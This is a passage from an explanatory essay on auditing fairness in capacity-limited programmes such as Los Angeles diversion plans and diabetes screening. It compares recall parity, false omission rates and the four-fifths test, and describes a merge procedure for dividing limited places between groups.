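| 90 and 60 | 1.5% and 1.5% | 5.92% and 3.94% | 1.50 |
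| 0 and 150 | 0% and 3.75% | 6.00% and 3.86% | 1.56 |

An auditor who tolerated ratios up to 1.25 would reject all three lists, including the one that gives everybody in need the same chance. If both groups had a prevalence of 4%, the same auditor would accept a list that gave all 150 places to one group, because the false omission rates would be 3.86% and 4.00%. The verdict depends almost entirely on the prevalences, which the programme does not control.

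A manager who adopted the measure as a target would do more damage than the auditor. The first of the three lists has the smallest gap, so the manager would give every place to group 1 and none to the 4,000 people in need in group 2. In the published figures for Los Angeles, prevalence among Hispanic people is between that among white people and that among black people. An office that tried to narrow the gaps among those three groups would have given all its places to black people and none to Hispanic people, whom the unadjusted ranking already reached less often than the other two groups.

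Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, although for a punitive decision. They trained a model on the records from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation and treated a needless detention as ten times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. The best single cut-off was then a predicted risk of 85%, so the model detained relatively few people. The false omission rates, here the share of released defendants who reoffended, were 38% for white defendants and 46% for all others, close to the prevalences of 40% and 49%. To equalise the rates, the best rule raised the cut-off for white defendants to 98% and lowered it for everyone else to 62%. Both rates were then 40%, the same as the white prevalence, which means that the rule detained almost no white defendants. Parity was possible only because the number of detentions was not fixed, whereas a programme with 150 places could not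 have lowered one group's cut-off that far.

### Dividing by the whole group

The Fairness Tree offers a similar measure for assistive programmes, the number of false negatives divided by the size of the group. It differs from the false omission rate only in keeping the selected people in the denominator:

(P_g − t_g) / N_g = prevalence × (1 − recall).

When recall is near zero, this too almost equals prevalence. In Los Angeles it was 4.39%. If every place again goes to group 1, equalising the two groups' rates requires N × (p1 − p2) / q places. In the example, that is 2,000 places with perfect precision and 2,740 with 73% precision, barely fewer than before. With 150 places, the gap shrinks from 2.00 points to 1.85.

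Under this version, a programme can no longer raise a group's rate by giving places to members without need, because doing so changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction. But a manager who wanted to narrow the gap would still give every place to the group with the higher prevalence. If recall is equal, the ratio of the two groups' rates is the ratio of their prevalences. A programme with recall parity will therefore have unequal rates whenever prevalence differs, unless it reaches everybody in need.

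### Does the gap still matter?

The gap still matters. A difference of two percentage points between groups of 100,000 means that about 2,000 more people in group 1 go without help they need. A city should know this when it decides how many plans to pay for or where to open a clinic. The gap may also reflect unfairness that began well before the model, for instance if heavier policing has led to more recorded bookings in one group.

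However, the city could have learned nearly all of this from the prevalences before the programme selected anyone. An empty list would have left a gap of 2.00 points in false omission rates, and even the most one-sided list of 150 leaves 1.86. A gap of that size may be a good reason to criticise the budget, but it hardly seems a reason to criticise the list.

Equal recall already gives group 1 more of the places, 90 out of 150 in the example. Its greater unmet need is not a good reason to give it first claim on the other 60, because that would take help from people in need in group 2 and give it to people in group 1 who, as far as the data can show, need it no more. Group 1 is worse off on average, but the programme serves individuals, and having fewer neighbours in need does not make the 60 people who would lose their places any better off.

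### When the measure becomes usable

The false omission rate is a sensible measure when a programme is large enough that being passed over suggests a person is at low risk. A clinic that does not screen a patient for diabetes, for example, is in effect treating that patient as low-risk, and it has reason to want that judgement to be equally reliable in every group.

Ghani's slides, *Using Data Science to Achieve Fair and Equitable Outcomes*, describe a screening project that used the measure in this way. It appears to be the project reported in *Supporting Proactive Diabetes Screenings to Improve Health Outcomes* (Ackerman, Clary and colleagues, 2018), which was carried out with AllianceChicago, a network of community health centres, using the records of 1.1 million patients. The model predicted who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within three years of a visit. The test set held 205,485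 patients who saw a doctor in 2014, and 7,154 of them (3.5%) later received the diagnosis. The team judged overall performance by recall among the k patients the clinics had the resources to screen, and compared false omission rates by age, ethnicity and sex. It compared current practice with several models, including the best one overall, the best one for Hispanic patients and one chosen for fairness by race.

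That comparison is uninformative if k is too small. If the clinics could screen only 150 of those patients, the false omission rate could not fall below 3.41%, even with perfect predictions, and differences between groups would again reflect differences in prevalence.

Real screening programmes are far larger. In 2015 the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations determine what American health insurers must cover, recommended screening overweight and obese adults aged 40 to 70. O’Brien, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening*, checked this rule against earlier records from six health centres in the AllianceChicago network. They had test results for 29,946 patients, of whom 8,478 (28.3%) developed diabetes or prediabetes within three years. The rule would have selected 9,844 patients, about a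 third. Among those it would have passed over, 23.2% developed one of the two conditions, about five percentage points below the rate among all the patients. The drop is modest for a programme with so many places because the rule was not a very good predictor and caught only 45% of cases.

The rule excludes everybody under 40. Among patients in that age range with test results, 13.1% of white patients, 25.2% of black patients and 30.7% of Hispanic patients developed diabetes or prediabetes. Since the rule selects none of them, these prevalences are also the false omission rates, as in a programme with no places. By the formula above, lowering the rate for the 7,476 Hispanic patients under 40 to the white rate would take at least 1,515 screenings with perfect prediction, or about 5,100 if only 38.8% of the screenings found a case, as among the patients whom the rule selected. The rule already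 provides for nearly 10,000 screenings, so a health system could close the gap by changing whom it screens, though at the lower precision it would have to redirect about half of them. These figures come only from patients whom the clinics tested, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that the rates among all patients may differ.

A better model makes the false omission rate even more responsive. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has a diabetes risk model that was developed and validated on the records of about 3.4 million adults in Northern California (HCPLive, 2026). At a cut-off that flags roughly the top fifth of patients, the model has a recall of 80% and leaves 81% of those who did not develop diabetes unflagged (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). About 1% of the patients developed diabetes within a year. These figures imply a false omission rate of 0.25%, a quarter of prevalence.

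The three programmes differ because of a simple relationship that follows from the definitions:

false omission rate / prevalence = (1 − recall) / (1 − selection rate).

| Programme | Selection rate | Recall | Prevalence | False omission rate | False omission rate as a share of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 150 plans | 0.04% | 0.6% | 4.42% | 4.40% | 99% |
| Task Force screening rule | 33% | 45% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 82% |
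| Kaiser Permanente model | about 20% | 80% | 1.01% | 0.25% | 25% |

An analyst should calculate the last column at the capacity the programme will have, since results at another cut-off may be misleading. Goethals and colleagues applied several standard methods for reducing bias to one data set and found that the gap in selection rates between groups varied widely as capacity changed.

A low figure in the last column does not mean that equal recall will also equalise false omission rates. If prevalence is twice as high in one group as in another, equalising those rates requires the programme to miss roughly half as large a share of the cases in that group. When recall is 80% in the lower-prevalence group, it has to be a little over 90% in the other, which may be within reach for a health system that can screen a fifth of its patients. When recall is 0.6% in the lower-prevalence group, as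 it was across the whole Los Angeles pool, it has to be more than 50% in the other.

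## If recall is one minus the false negative rate, why does the choice matter?

Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%, so two groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates. Choosing between them therefore matters much less than rejecting the false omission rate. Rodolfa and colleagues concede that the two criteria are equivalent, but they chose recall for Los Angeles because it is "easier in practice" and gives more meaningful ratios between groups. The bottom row of the Fairness Tree adds no new criterion and changes only how an auditor expresses a shortfall when parity is not exact, which is usually the case because places can only be handed out whole.

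### Ratios and differences

The gap in percentage points is the same size whichever rate is used. If two groups have recalls r1 and r2, their false negative rates are 1 − r1 and 1 − r2, and the difference between those is r1 − r2 with the sign reversed. *Bring Your Own Prompts* accordingly treats a difference in false negative rates as equivalent to a difference in equal opportunity. The ratio between the groups does depend on which rate is used, as two figures from Los Angeles illustrate. When Rodolfa and colleagues selected the 150 highest scores without any adjustment, recall was 0.81% for the best-served group and 0.66% for white people.

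| | Best-served group | White people | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.15 points | 1.23 |
| False negative rate | 99.19% | 99.34% | 0.15 points | 0.998 |

Among people in need, those in the best-served group were 23% more likely than white people to get a plan and 0.2% less likely to miss out. An auditor who sees only the second figure will think the groups fared the same.

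Auditors use both ratios and differences. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) allows either and defines equal opportunity as a ratio of true positive rates. An auditing tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reports the difference in recall on a scale from −1 to +1. The Los Angeles gap would be 0.0015 on that scale, and even a group with no places would be only 0.0081 behind the best-served one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a ratio for selection rates and a difference for equal opportunity.

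### The four-fifths test

An auditor who uses ratios has to decide how far from 1 is too far. Many borrow the four-fifths rule from American guidelines on hiring, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign. Saleiro and colleagues turned the rule into a general test for their toolkit, Aequitas. A group passes on a given measure if the ratio of its value to the reference group's lies between τ and 1/τ, where τ is a tolerance the user can set.

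The toolkit paper mentions 80% only as an example, but the Aequitas code sets τ to 0.8 by default (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018, *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness*). *Understanding Output*, a page of the Aequitas documentation, also treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The popularity of the 80% rule doesn't prove that it suits every measure, and *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of another toolkit, Fairlearn, warns of a "very common misuse" involving the rule.

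In Los Angeles, the recall ratio of 1.23 narrowly passes. With white people as the reference, a group would fail if its recall were below 0.53%, so the test has some chance of detecting a shortfall like the one among Hispanic people.

The same test on false negative rates cannot detect the disparity. A group with a recall of 0.53% has a false negative rate of 99.47%, which is 1.001 times the rate for white people. A group that received no plans at all would have a false negative rate of 100% and a ratio of 1.007, so it would still pass the test easily.

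If every group's recall is below 20%, every false negative rate lies between 80% and 100%, so the ratio between any two groups' rates cannot exceed 1.25. A programme that reaches fewer than a fifth of the people in need in each group will therefore always pass a test that allows ratios up to 1.25, whoever gets the places.

The 2018 code makes this easy to overlook. It tests recall and the false negative rate separately, but its summary of "Type II" parity, meant for assistive programmes, combines the false negative rate with the false omission rate and leaves out recall. In a programme with 150 places, the false negative rates pass automatically and the false omission rates reflect prevalence, so the summary shows almost nothing about who got the places. The code's overall verdict also compares selection rates, which would show if a group got no places, but users have to check the separate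 recall test to see how people in need fared.

The choice of reference group matters too. Saleiro and colleagues suggest the largest group, the group with the lowest value or a historically favoured group. If the best-served group in Los Angeles were the reference, any group with a recall below 0.65% would fail, and white people would only just pass. Two groups can also both pass when one's recall is more than one and a half times the other's, because ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 to the reference group's recall are both acceptable.

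### What happens as a programme grows

Whether the recall ratio is the more sensitive of the two depends on the share of people in need that the programme can serve. In *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014), the lawyer James Scanlan describes a pattern he has pointed out since 1987. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. The recall ratio therefore tends to be more sensitive when places are few and selection is rare, and the ratio of false negative rates tends to be more sensitive near full coverage, when few people are missed.

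Scanlan illustrates the pattern with test scores, and the same method works for a ranked list. Suppose the scores of people in need follow bell curves with the same spread in groups A and B, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The programme uses one cut-off for everybody and lowers it as it gets more places. Both ratios are group B's rate divided by group A's.

| Recall in A and B | Gap in points | Recall ratio | False negative ratio |
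|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.24% | 0.8 | 0.24 (fails) | 1.01 (passes) |
| 5% and 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.32 (fails) | 1.04 (passes) |
| 20% and 9.0% | 11.0 | 0.45 (fails) | 1.14 (passes) |
| 50% and 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 (fails) | 1.38 (fails) |
| 80% and 63.4% | 16.6 | 0.79 (fails) | 1.83 (fails) |
| 95% and 87.4% | 7.6 | 0.92 (passes) | 2.52 (fails) |
| 99% and 96.6% | 2.4 | 0.98 (passes) | 3.39 (fails) |

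The model ranks people the same way in every row, and only the number of places changes. In the first row, people in need in group B are about a quarter as likely to get a place as those in group A, yet the false negative ratio is almost exactly 1. In the last row, the recall ratio is nearly 1, although people in need in group B are more than three times as likely to be missed as those in group A.

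The recall ratio is further from 1, in proportion, than the false negative ratio when the two groups' recalls add up to less than 100%, and the false negative ratio is further from 1 when they add up to more. In a programme like the one in Los Angeles, the sum is far below 100%. In a health system that flags 80% of future diabetes cases, it is probably above 100%, so that system should watch the false negative ratio.

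A vaccination campaign can cross this point within a few years. Scanlan reanalyses figures from a 2008 study by Morita and colleagues of the effect of requiring hepatitis B vaccination for school entry. Every child is meant to have the vaccine, so the vaccination rate is in effect the campaign's recall.

| Grade and year | White and black children vaccinated | Gap in points | Ratio of vaccinated (black / white) | Ratio of unvaccinated (black / white) |
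|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade, 1996, before the rule | 8% and 3% | 5 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| Fifth grade, 1997, after the rule | 46% and 33% | 13 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Ninth grade, 1996, before the rule | 46% and 32% | 14 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Ninth grade, 1997, after the rule | 89% and 84% | 5 | 0.94 | 1.45 |

Morita and colleagues compared vaccination rates and concluded that the requirement had greatly reduced racial disparities. If they had compared the shares of children without the vaccine, they would have found that disparities had grown in both grades. The gap in percentage points grew among fifth graders and shrank among ninth graders. The result of a four-fifths test also depends on which rate is used, since the fifth graders of 1996 fail on vaccination and pass on non-vaccination, while the ninth graders of 1997 do the reverse.

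### An older dispute in health research

Health researchers have met this problem many times, usually without noticing it. Scanlan recounts that in 2005 the National Center for Health Statistics, an American federal agency, acknowledged that the two ratios can move in opposite directions and recommended measuring every disparity by the adverse outcome, for consistency. This could produce odd results. By 2013, a study from the Center had found its largest healthcare gap between black and white people in the share without a regular source of care, even though 93.5% of black people and 96.9% of white people had one. That year, an official at the Center's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, remarked that there was little room for disparities once vaccination rates reached 95%.

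The Center's rule would be bad for Los Angeles. Missing out on a plan is the adverse outcome, so the office would have to compare false negative rates, and it would find no disparity no matter what it did. A rule of always comparing recall would be equally bad for a vaccination campaign that reaches nearly everyone.

Scanlan rejects other researchers' view that relative and absolute measures are both valid and that choosing between them is a value judgement. He imagines four employers who differ only in how many people they hire. All four hire from the same two groups, whose qualifications differ by half a standard deviation. The ratio of hiring rates makes the most selective employer look the most biased, while the ratio of rejection rates makes it look the least biased. Scanlan thinks it absurd to call an employer more biased in selecting people and less biased in rejecting them, since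 each applicant is selected or rejected in a single decision. Elwert, in *Misreading Racial Disparities*, likewise treats such apparent trends as an artefact of relying only on ratios of percentages.

Scanlan instead calculates, from the two rates, the distance between the bell curves that would have produced them. By this measure, the vaccination requirement did narrow the gap, from 0.47 to 0.34 standard deviations in the fifth grade and from 0.37 to 0.24 in the ninth. The method assumes that the underlying distributions are bell-shaped, which Scanlan admits is seldom certain.

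For the Los Angeles recalls of 0.81% and 0.66%, the method gives a distance of about 0.07 standard deviations. This small distance suggests that the model ranked people in need similarly in the two groups. It also explains why recall ratios are a poor guide to whether one model is more skewed than another. Rodolfa and colleagues found disparities in recall ranging from 50% in the Kansas programme to 250% in an El Salvador programme for students at risk of dropping out. Those programmes had different capacities and different rates of need, so the ratios alone are not enough to tell which model was worse. Similarly, if a city doubles its places and its recall ratio moves closer to 1, that is not evidence that its model has improved.

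Recall parity is about the chance that someone in need gets a place, which depends on capacity as well as on the model. When the cut-off is far out in the tail, a small difference between two groups' bell curves can become a large relative difference in their chances. If the curves are half a standard deviation apart, someone in need in one group can have a quarter of the chance of someone in the other, and that disadvantage matters to them even though the curves are close.

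### Is the gap too small to matter?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the recall ratio makes a trivial gap look serious. The gap of 0.15 percentage points in Los Angeles is 1.5 people for every 1,000 in need. Closing it would still leave more than 99% of people in need in both groups without a plan.

But the office reached only 5.9 people for every 1,000 in need. If 1.5 per 1,000 is too few to matter, it is hard to see why 5.9 per 1,000 should be enough to justify the programme. By the same standard, excluding a group entirely would also be trivial, since only about six people per 1,000 in need in that group would lose a place. The office has only 150 places to share out, and a ratio compares the groups' chances of getting one. Nobody should quote it as a measure of how much of the city's unmet need the programme could remove.

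The critic has a stronger point about the number of people involved. In the audit by Saleiro and colleagues, white people held 10% of the top 150 places, which is 15 people. If the recall figures came from the same list, there were at most about 2,300 white people in need, and raising their recall from 0.66% to 0.81% would have taken about three more true positives. Chance could easily produce a shortfall of that size.

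In very small groups the recall ratio can become meaningless. Suppose a group has 100 people in need and the reference group has a recall of 0.59%. If the programme reaches nobody in the small group, the ratio is 0, and if it reaches one person, the ratio is 1.7. No whole number of places would pass a four-fifths test.

### What an audit should report

An audit should therefore report both groups' recalls, the ratio between them and the counts used to calculate them. In the earlier example, where a programme fills 160 places by highest score, the audit would report that 84 of the 600 people in need in the smaller group got a place (a recall of 14%), compared with 24 of the 400 in the larger group (6%), giving a recall ratio of 0.43.

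The false negative rates are 86% and 94%, a ratio of 1.09, so an audit that relied on them would pass this list. The recall ratio, however, shows that people in need in the larger group had less than half the chance of a place that those in the smaller group had. The programme would have to reach 32 more of them to match the smaller group's recall, which is far too many to attribute to rounding. If the programme later grew until the two recalls added up to more than 100%, the audit should add the false negative ratio, because the recall ratio would then start to obscure differences in the share of people missed.

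## How are the places shared out so that recall is equal?

A programme can close a gap like that one without changing its model. It keeps the ranking within each group and changes only the number of places each group gets. Rodolfa and colleagues found those numbers in Los Angeles with a simple procedure that starts from a past cohort, meaning everybody who was in the pool on some earlier date. The analyst already knows which of these people turned out to be in need.

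1. Rank the people in each group separately, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down each list and write beside every person the group's running recall, which is the share of its people in need who have appeared so far.
3. Merge the lists into one, with the lowest running recall at the top. If two people have the same running recall, the one nearer the top of their own group's list goes first.
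4. Stop after k people and count how many of them come from each group.
5. In the next cohort, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest scores.

### A worked example

Suppose that group A has 10 people in need, group B has 5, and the programme has five places. The five highest scorers in group A have the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the person was in need. The top three in group B have the outcomes 1, 0, 1. Serving a person in need adds 10 percentage points to recall in group A and 20 in group B. Recall after each place is therefore 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 40% in group A, and 20%, 20% and 40% in group B.

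The table shows the merged list. A1 is the person with the highest score in group A, A2 the next, and so on.

| Place | Person | In need? | Running recall in own group | Recall in A and B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Yes | 10% | 10% and 0% |
| 2 | B1 | Yes | 20% | 10% and 20% |
| 3 | A2 | Yes | 20% | 20% and 20% |
| 4 | B2 | No | 20% | 20% and 20% |
| 5 | A3 | No | 20% | 20% and 20% |
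| 6 | A4 | Yes | 30% | 30% and 20% |
| 7 | B3 | Yes | 40% | 30% and 40% |
| 8 | A5 | Yes | 40% | 40% and 40% |

A2 and B2 tie on both running recall and position, so either could go first. After five places, group A has three and group B has two. The programme has reached two of the ten people in need in A and one of the five in B, so recall is 20% in each group.

The recalls match with five places, differ by 10 points with six or seven, and match again with eight. The loss from equalising recall is also unusually large in this example, because the fourth and fifth places go to people who were not in need. Giving group A four places and group B one would have reached four people instead of three, with recalls of 30% in A and 20% in B. Such rounding matters much less in a list of 150 drawn from thousands of people in need.

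### Why the lists are merged by recall

The merge works because the number of people in need in each group is fixed, so each extra person served from a group's list either raises that group's recall or leaves it unchanged. As the target recall rises from zero, no group needs fewer places to meet it, so the total number of places never falls and passes k only once. Apart from ties and rounding, only one division of k places therefore gives equal recall. The merged list also keeps each group's members in order of score, so wherever the programme stops, each group's places go to its highest scorers.

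Unlike recall, precision can fall as a group gets more places. As group A goes from one place to five, its precision is 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% and then 80%. As group B goes from one place to three, its precision is 100%, 50% and then 67%. An analyst who wanted equal precision could share out three places (two for A and one for B) or six (three each), but not four or five.

Since equal recall has only one solution, some more elaborate methods lead to the same list. Celis and colleagues, for example, proposed a method that corrects the scores themselves. Rodolfa and colleagues worked through its algebra for the case where recall is the measure to equalise and the analyst knows everybody's group. The correction then reduces to

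corrected score = (1 + λ_g / π_g) × original score − 0.5,

where the original score is the estimated chance of need, π_g is the share of the whole pool that is both in group g and in need, and λ_g is a constant that the method finds for each group. Everybody in a group has their score multiplied by the same number. This moves the group up or down relative to the others but leaves the order within it alone, so a list of k people with equal recall will contain the same people as before. The extra machinery is useful when the analyst has to guess which group people belong to.

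### From one cohort to the next

A programme can do the merge only for a past pool, because it cannot calculate running recall until it knows who was in need. For its current pool, it carries over only the number of places per group. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) explain in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* that they carry over these numbers, not the scores at the cut-offs, because scores drift over time. Fixed numbers of places always add up to k, but a fixed pair of cut-offs might admit 130 people in one period and 180 in the next.

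The division of places can still become out of date. Suppose that group B has eight people in need in the next cohort instead of five, and its two places again reach one of them. Its recall falls to 12.5%, while group A's stays at 20% if nothing has changed there. The analyst can't discover this until the outcomes are known, which takes a year in Johnson County because the model there predicts bookings over the following 12 months.

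Rodolfa and colleagues used past records to test how well numbers set on an earlier cohort work after a delay. They trained models on one cohort, used the next to choose a model and set the number of places for each group, and measured recall on a third. They then moved all three cohorts forward in time and repeated the test. In Johnson County, recall on the unadjusted lists was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for black people, and using the numbers from the earlier cohort brought the ratio close to 1. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, also improved but varied more. These tests support using an earlier cohort's numbers when conditions change gradually. They give less support for doing so in a city that has just changed its policing, because the size of each group's need and the meaning of a booking could both change at once.

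### The four options in Los Angeles

Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) presented the City Attorney's Office with four ways to correct the shortfall among Hispanic people in the unadjusted top 150. The office could aim for equal recall or for recall in proportion to each group's prevalence, and it could meet either target by redistributing the 150 places or by adding more. Adding places would bring the total to 218 for equal recall and 228 for proportional recall.

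At 150 places, the correction lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, so the list would have contained 106 people who came back instead of 109. The total loss is small, but some groups would have lost more than others. If those 106 true positives were spread evenly across the 18,374 people in need, recall would be about 0.58% in every group. Before the correction, it was 0.81% in the best-served group and 0.66% among white people, so both would have lost places to Hispanic people.

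The larger list avoids this by raising recall in the groups that are behind. If every group had the best-served group's recall of 0.81%, the office would reach about 149 people in need, or roughly 68% of 218. It would have to write 68 more plans, an increase of 45%, to reach about 40 more people than the unadjusted list. About 59% of the extra plans would go to somebody who came back, a lower share than for the first 150 but still more than 13 times the prevalence in the pool. It is unclear whether the office could find the staff to write them.

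### Recall in proportion to prevalence

The proportional option gives a higher recall to groups in which need is more common. The targets were 1.04% for black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people. The white target is the recall white people already had in the unadjusted list, and the other two are higher in proportion to prevalence. These targets are evidently for the list of 228, because even a recall of 0.66% for everybody in need would require about 121 true positives, and the best 150 places contained only 109.

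This option is worth considering because equal recall leaves the ratio between the groups' unmet need unchanged. In the earlier example of two groups of 100,000 people, with 6% and 4% in need, a recall of 10% in both would mean helping 600 people in one and 400 in the other. If the programme solved the problem for everyone it helped, need would fall to 5.4% and 3.6%, and the ratio would still be 1.5.

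Now suppose that the programme still helps 1,000 people but makes recall proportional to prevalence, at about 11.5% in the first group and 7.7% in the second. It then helps 692 people in the first group and 308 in the second. Need falls to 5.31% and 3.69%, and the ratio between the two rates drops from 1.50 to 1.44. An office that wants to reduce racial disparities in who gets booked, not just avoid adding to them, has a reason to prefer this result.

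The same merge can make recall proportional to prevalence if the analyst divides each running recall by the group's prevalence before putting the people in order. If group A in the worked example had a prevalence of 10% and group B a prevalence of 5%, the top seven places would go to five people from A and two from B. Recall would be 40% in A and 20% in B, the same two-to-one ratio as prevalence.

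Even if all 228 plans on the list permanently kept their owners from returning, the ratio of need between black and white people in Los Angeles would fall only from 1.58 to 1.57.

The rule does, however, greatly change who gets help. A black person in need would be 58% more likely to get a plan than a white person in need, which breaks recall parity and would fail the four-fifths test. The gap is larger per head, with the office correctly reaching about two and a half times as many black people as white people for every 1,000 members of each group in the pool. This is because a group's true positives as a share of all its members equal its recall multiplied by its prevalence, so if recall is proportional to prevalence, that share grows with the square of prevalence. The office would also rely more heavily on recorded bookings, because an error in a group's measured prevalence would now affect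 both its estimated need and the recall it was entitled to.

### What became of the system

All these figures come from tests on past records. When the study appeared in January 2020, the office was implementing the system internally and exploring its deployment. A few weeks later, in written testimony to the US House Financial Services Committee, Ghani (2020) called the Los Angeles project "preliminary work" with the potential to produce equitable outcomes.

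The unit that commissioned the model, Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion, carried on, but its best-documented programme, LA DOOR, finds people through outreach and referrals instead. *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR* (Labriola, Sobol and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the scheme, which the unit designed for people at risk of a new misdemeanour case linked to drugs, mental illness or homelessness, much the same population as the model was meant to identify. A team of social workers and other staff visits five places in the city with persistent open drug use, a different one each weekday, and approaches anybody who might want its services. Other clients come by referral. The scheme enrolled 1,102 people between January 2020 and February 2023.

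The Los Angeles City Attorney's *Existing Programs and Data Within the Office of the City Attorney* (2024), an inventory prepared for the city council, describes 13 programmes, including LA DOOR, for preventing offences or diverting cases from court. None of the descriptions mentions a predictive model or plans written in advance for people on a list. The office may still use the system, since an inventory of programmes could easily leave out a tool that staff use internally. It remains unclear whether anybody in Los Angeles ever got a plan because the model had picked them out.

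### Why not make the model fairer?

Many researchers have tried to make the model itself fairer instead of correcting its results by setting places by group. Lamba and colleagues compared several of these approaches with the merge. They used the programmes in Johnson County, San Jose and El Salvador, and a hypothetical one for DonorsChoose, an American charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms. That programme would advise 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding target, and the groups were poorer and richer schools. Every model had a sizeable recall gap when the team chose it for precision alone.

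Officials often suggest leaving the protected attribute out of the model. This narrowed the recall gap somewhat for DonorsChoose and in El Salvador but did not close it, and in El Salvador it reduced precision somewhat. It made no difference in San Jose. In Johnson County, where the attribute was race, the gap grew slightly. A model can often infer the attribute from other data, and including the attribute can help it predict well for the disadvantaged group.

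Resampling the training data, so that the model learns from a different mix of people, was just as unpredictable. Lamba and colleagues tried six mixes, such as equal numbers from each group or equal rates of need in each. Many helped for DonorsChoose and in El Salvador, but none produced a fair list in the other two programmes. One mix changed the rate of need only in the disadvantaged group, and for DonorsChoose it left that group with no places.

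A team that has trained hundreds of models could choose one with a small recall gap. For DonorsChoose, this closed the gap but nearly halved precision. In Johnson County, the recall ratio still averaged 1.27 after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the gap did not shrink at all. The method works only if one of the candidates is fair. Every model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained for one period in Johnson County had a significant gap before they adjusted how the places were shared out.

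Developers can also build the fairness rule into training, so that the computer looks for the most accurate model among those with equal false negative rates, and therefore equal recall. Lamba and colleagues tested such a method, developed by Zafar and colleagues, and allowed almost no difference between the groups. The gap shrank only slightly in three programmes and grew in El Salvador.

The method fails because it equalises recall at the score above which the model classifies people as in need, usually 0.5. A programme with few places selects only people far above that score, where the constraint does not apply. Two groups can have equal recall at 0.5 while nearly all of the highest scores belong to one of them. In Johnson County, the top 500 from a constrained model were no more balanced than the top 500 from an ordinary one.

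Some tools, including Fairlearn, avoid the problem by giving only a yes or no for each person. The programme could then draw k names at random from those marked yes, and recall would still be equal on average. But the programme could not favour the people most likely to be in need, so precision would fall to the average for everybody marked yes.

A training method designed for a fixed number of places could in principle do better, but Lamba and colleagues knew of none in 2021. The mathematics is difficult because training usually improves a model through small adjustments, and a small adjustment may leave the list of k people unchanged or suddenly replace someone on it.

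**Separate models for each group.** Dwork and colleagues suggested using a different model for each group, because the signs of need may differ between groups. Lamba and colleagues tried this both by choosing the best existing model for each group and by training new models on each group's records alone. Scores from different models are not comparable, so they used the merge to divide the places. Most of the resulting lists were close to parity but no more precise than those from a single model with the same adjustment. When they instead applied one cut-off to the combined scores, neither fairness nor precision improved, so the gain in fairness seems to have come from the merge rather than the separate models.

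Separate models can also harm small groups. In San Jose, where there were only 4,593 properties to learn from, training on each group alone lowered precision considerably and reversed the recall gap. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues found that separate models did less for Hispanic people than a single model did. They suspect overfitting. When an analyst picks the best of many models for a small group, the chosen model has often done well by chance, so its precision on the past cohort overstates its future precision. The merge then gives the group too few places, because the group appears to need fewer to reach the same recall. In an experiment that varied the Hispanic share of the pool, separate models became competitive only when that share was above 20%.

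The merge was the only method that consistently reduced the gap in all four programmes when applied to a single model, and in most cases it removed the gap entirely. Applying it after any of the other methods also made their results fairer, but the combination was no more precise than the merge alone. The loss of precision was negligible. The comparison is limited because the people who ran it had also developed the merge, and they tried only one method of constrained training. However, that method failed for a reason that would apply to any constraint that holds at a different cut-off from the one the programme uses.

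### One cut-off for everybody

A more recent study shows what happens when a programme rules out separate cut-offs. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, require one cut-off for everybody because they regard group-specific ones as unlawful in American hiring and lending. Their method chooses the cut-off that minimises

α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × recall gap,

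where the weights α, β and γ express how much the programme cares about missed cases, wasted places and fairness. If more people pass this cut-off than the programme can serve, the method raises it until the number fits.

Once capacity determines the cut-off, γ has no effect, and the programme takes the k highest scores as it would have done without considering fairness. With places for a quarter of the pool, this happened in 81% of the combinations of data, models and weights that Singh and colleagues tried. In their main comparison, recall differed by 25 percentage points between men and women in income records, by 32 points between African American and other defendants in the COMPAS data, and by less than one point between older and younger patients in a diabetes data set. A single cut-off is therefore not always unfair, but if the gap is large, the programme cannot close it.

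They also report that raising γ from 0.5 to 3 in the COMPAS data cut the average gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, while average recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Under their rule, γ can affect the outcome only when the cut-off is stricter than capacity requires, which leaves some places empty. The gap therefore narrowed through levelling down, that is, by helping fewer people.

Singh and colleagues also compared their method with equalized odds, which found people in need no more often than a lottery would have. They conclude that strict fairness rules can cancel out the benefit of a model's predictions when capacity is tight. That result does not extend to recall parity, because equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates across groups, and Singh and colleagues did not test equal recall alone. The merge keeps the model's ranking within each group and fills every place.

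## What does equal recall cost in people reached?

The merge gives some places to people with lower scores than others who are left out, so a programme that equalises recall will usually reach fewer people in need with the same number of places. Equalising recall made almost no difference to the number reached in the four programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues compared, but Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that it can make a programme miss nearly everyone it would otherwise have reached. These findings are compatible because the loss depends on how the scores behave near each group's cut-off, which an analyst can check in past records.

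### Four programmes that lost almost nothing

Rodolfa and colleagues drew three of their programmes from their own work with public agencies. Those agencies' records are confidential, so the team added a fourth programme, built on public data from DonorsChoose, that other researchers could rerun.

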